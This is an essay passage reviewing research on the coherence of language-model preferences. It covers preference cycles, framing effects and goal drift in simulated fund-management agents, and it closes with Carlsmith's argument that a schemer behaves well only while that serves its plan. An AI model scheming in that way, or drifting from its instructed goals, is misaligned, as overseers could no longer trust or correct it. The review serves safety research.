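P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, if a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0, a parrot has 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the comparisons and uses them to predict the others.

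These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles like the fruit trader's also became rarer, with a probability below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that tossed a coin for every pair. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the models could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

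Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems as they get larger. Their results are good evidence that most of these choices come from one ranking. But even the robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition ranked outcomes coherently without writing better for the ones they preferred. The list of outcomes also makes coherence fairly easy, because almost any model that understands English would rank the kayak above the asteroid, and preferences rarely form cycles among options that far apart.

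### Cycles among close alternatives

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used options that were harder to tell apart. Seven models with published weights compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the maze experiments, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking produces those three choices. Even within one wording and one order, a single noisy ranking could not explain any model's choices on any task.

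The test behind this result is stricter than a search for cycles. It assumes that all the items' values are equally noisy, in which case x must beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and almost no noise. Then x beats y 53% of the time and y beats z almost always, but x beats z only 66% of the time. The test counts this as a violation, although all three figures come from a single ranking. Neither formula can explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

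Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that each answer comes from one of them. Such a mixture can produce cycles, as voting can. If a third of the answers come from the ranking x, y, z, a third from y, z, x and a third from z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two times in three. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for the moral dilemmas, and Gemma 4 31B needed only one. They see the need for several rankings as a sign of plural preferences. However, OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings for the populations of cities, where only one ranking is correct. Its extra rankings presumably reflect different guesses, not different values, and the same could be true of some of the others.

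### Leaving out "no preference"

When two options are nearly equal, a forced choice may show only how a model breaks ties. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and their utility functions fitted much better when they counted such pairs as 50–50. So GPT-4o behaves like the agent that always picks option A, but only when the options are close in value.

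Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had the same model compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again valued lives unequally on the scale that forced it to favour a country. When the scale included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

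The two findings are compatible, since GPT-4o can favor one side when it is forced to choose and still answer neutrally when it has that option. Khan and colleagues are right that the forced choices alone don't establish a deeply held bias. But the neutral answers don't rule one out, since training may have taught the model to give them whenever someone asks about the worth of lives. A system that has to send one ambulance to one of two addresses can't answer "No preference", so its forced choices would matter.

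### A new wording and a new job

Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the possible answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people in different countries. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in 82 models, each of which answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting dilemma 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers when the wording emphasised the risk to the individual and in 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation.

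By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long passage about software. But the correlation between utilities across very different outcomes can stay high even if a model changes its choices between outcomes it values about equally. The variations also didn't place the choice within a different task.

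Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether five language models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Among 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the order within categories often changed. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten lives to one could become about 25 to one or four to one.

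Exchange rates are fragile partly because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each good, where N is the quantity. If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of one are worth N₂ units of the other when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

If a is 0.5, a change of 0.45 in one of the b's multiplies the rate by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Utilities run from roughly −3 to 3, so such a change may hardly affect the ranking. The ranking of very different outcomes is therefore much better established than any estimate of how many lives a model would trade for one.

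Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. Changing the task significantly changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 of 60 tests, and those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 15. More capable models may thus be more coherent within one setting and more sensitive to a change of setting. Their goals may be no less steady, since a video script and a school essay have different audiences, and picking a different country for each may serve the user well. This explanation is less convincing for choices about lives, which shouldn't depend on whether the text is for a teacher.

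### Thirty quarters on the stock market

A single answer can't show whether a model will keep to a goal through a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as keeping its companies' carbon emissions low. The profitable companies were the polluting ones, so the model could not pursue both low emissions and high profits. For 30 simulated quarters, it received news reports and emails that argued for the competing goal but never ordered it to switch.

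The drift score compares how a model invests under pressure with how it invests when left alone. If it invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Also telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

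In a harder version, the models had instructions to pursue profits for up to 64 quarters as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to switch to cutting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting it kept many of the shares it already owned in polluting companies. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued profits.

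Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token of the same total length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they erased the conversation but kept the shares, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase, so the size of the portfolio wasn't the cause either. But when they replaced the model's own earlier replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of replies. They tentatively concluded that the models were imitating their own earlier behavior.

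If the drifting models are imitating their own earlier choices, they resemble the rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food has lost its value. Imitation may also explain some of the successes. A model under steady pressure can keep acting in line with its goal for 30 quarters by repeating its first decision, so a good score there doesn't show that it is still responding to the goal. The version with the switch is more informative because the right actions change.

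Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pressure alone produced almost no drift. They then let each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in the instructions. The instructions stated that goal explicitly, though people who take over a colleague's work may also assume that the colleague had good reasons.

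In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while a version that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. The standard version was more consistent if the candidate goal is profit, but the reasoning version was more consistent if it is following instructions. The drift score can't settle which goal to use, because it takes the current instructions as the goal.

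### Making the same mistake again

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept the question the same and repeated it at least 30 times. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as one would expect if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

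Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Then

- bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72,
- variance = 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) + 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.48.

The total error is 1.2, and 40% of it comes from variance. The table gives the same calculation for other patterns of answers.

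| Answers to the repeated question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the most reliable of the four, and its wrong answers are always the same, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. This is because the measure describes the composition of the remaining error, not how erratic a model is overall. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic version of the split, but found similar patterns with this one.

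They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual were much less consistent in their errors, though about equally accurate. But allowing models more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every case except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

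Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, but they measured whether choices among many outcomes fit one ranking. Both results can hold, because a model can have a perfect ranking and still make random mistakes in chemistry. Error-incoherence can also rise while answers become less scattered. If bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

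Neither the consistent part of the error nor the scattered part corresponds neatly to a goal. A model that always answers B may have a false belief rather than a different aim. We would expect scattered errors from a weak chess player who is trying hard to win. Such errors are evidence that a system isn't pursuing one particular wrong goal, but it may still be pursuing the right goal badly.

Hägele and colleagues predict from their results that advanced AI's failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had well-defined correct answers, and they expect bias, or systematic error, to dominate as models improve if the training itself rewards the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent's error was also systematic, even though its rewards were correct.

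### The human standard

People are the standard example of goal-directed agents, but their behavior is not very consistent either. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies of traits such as honesty and found that people's behavior in one situation seldom correlated above about 0.3 with their behavior in another. Seymour Epstein and others later showed that the correlations rise considerably when behavior is averaged over many occasions. If behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.2, the average over ten situations should correlate with the average over ten others at (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 0.71. Averaging also makes language models more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. By the human standard, then, a few inconsistent choices are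 weak evidence that a model has no goals. Behavior that looks inconsistent can also serve a single goal, since a person may be talkative at a party and silent in a library because they want to get on with others.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness helps to interpret this mixed record. Training could replace a clean system's goal without changing the machinery for pursuing it, whereas changing a messy system's goal would probably also change its beliefs, habits and skills.

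He gives two reasons to expect some messiness even in very capable systems. The first is that rules of thumb are fast, so a bond trader who has absorbed the right ones will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, though the same rules might fail in another market. The second is that values and abilities are entangled. In his example, an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities will probably work less efficiently than an equally able colleague who enjoys the tasks, because compassion interferes with the work.

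Carlsmith argues that messy agents can still be dangerous, using humans as evidence. Someone who often acts on impulse can also work out how to do an unfamiliar task, and people with ordinary lapses and contradictions have seized power over whole countries. These examples show that an agent can be dangerous without being perfectly consistent, but not how much consistency is enough.

A system's success on long plans depends heavily on whether it corrects its mistakes. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of ruining it, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. If the system catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues write that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that actions in the real world often can't be undone. Their forecast of accidents is therefore less secure for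 systems that check and repair their own work.

Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful model can rely largely on good habits, whereas a schemer has to behave well only while that serves its plan and then stop. The fund managers that pursued profits for 64 quarters before switching to emissions faced a similar demand, except that their instructions told them openly what to do. Success at that task shows that a model has an ability a schemer would need, but not that it is inclined to scheme. Menon and colleagues warn that resistance to drift has its own risks, because difficulty holding a goal over a long task has so far limited what a deceptive model could do.
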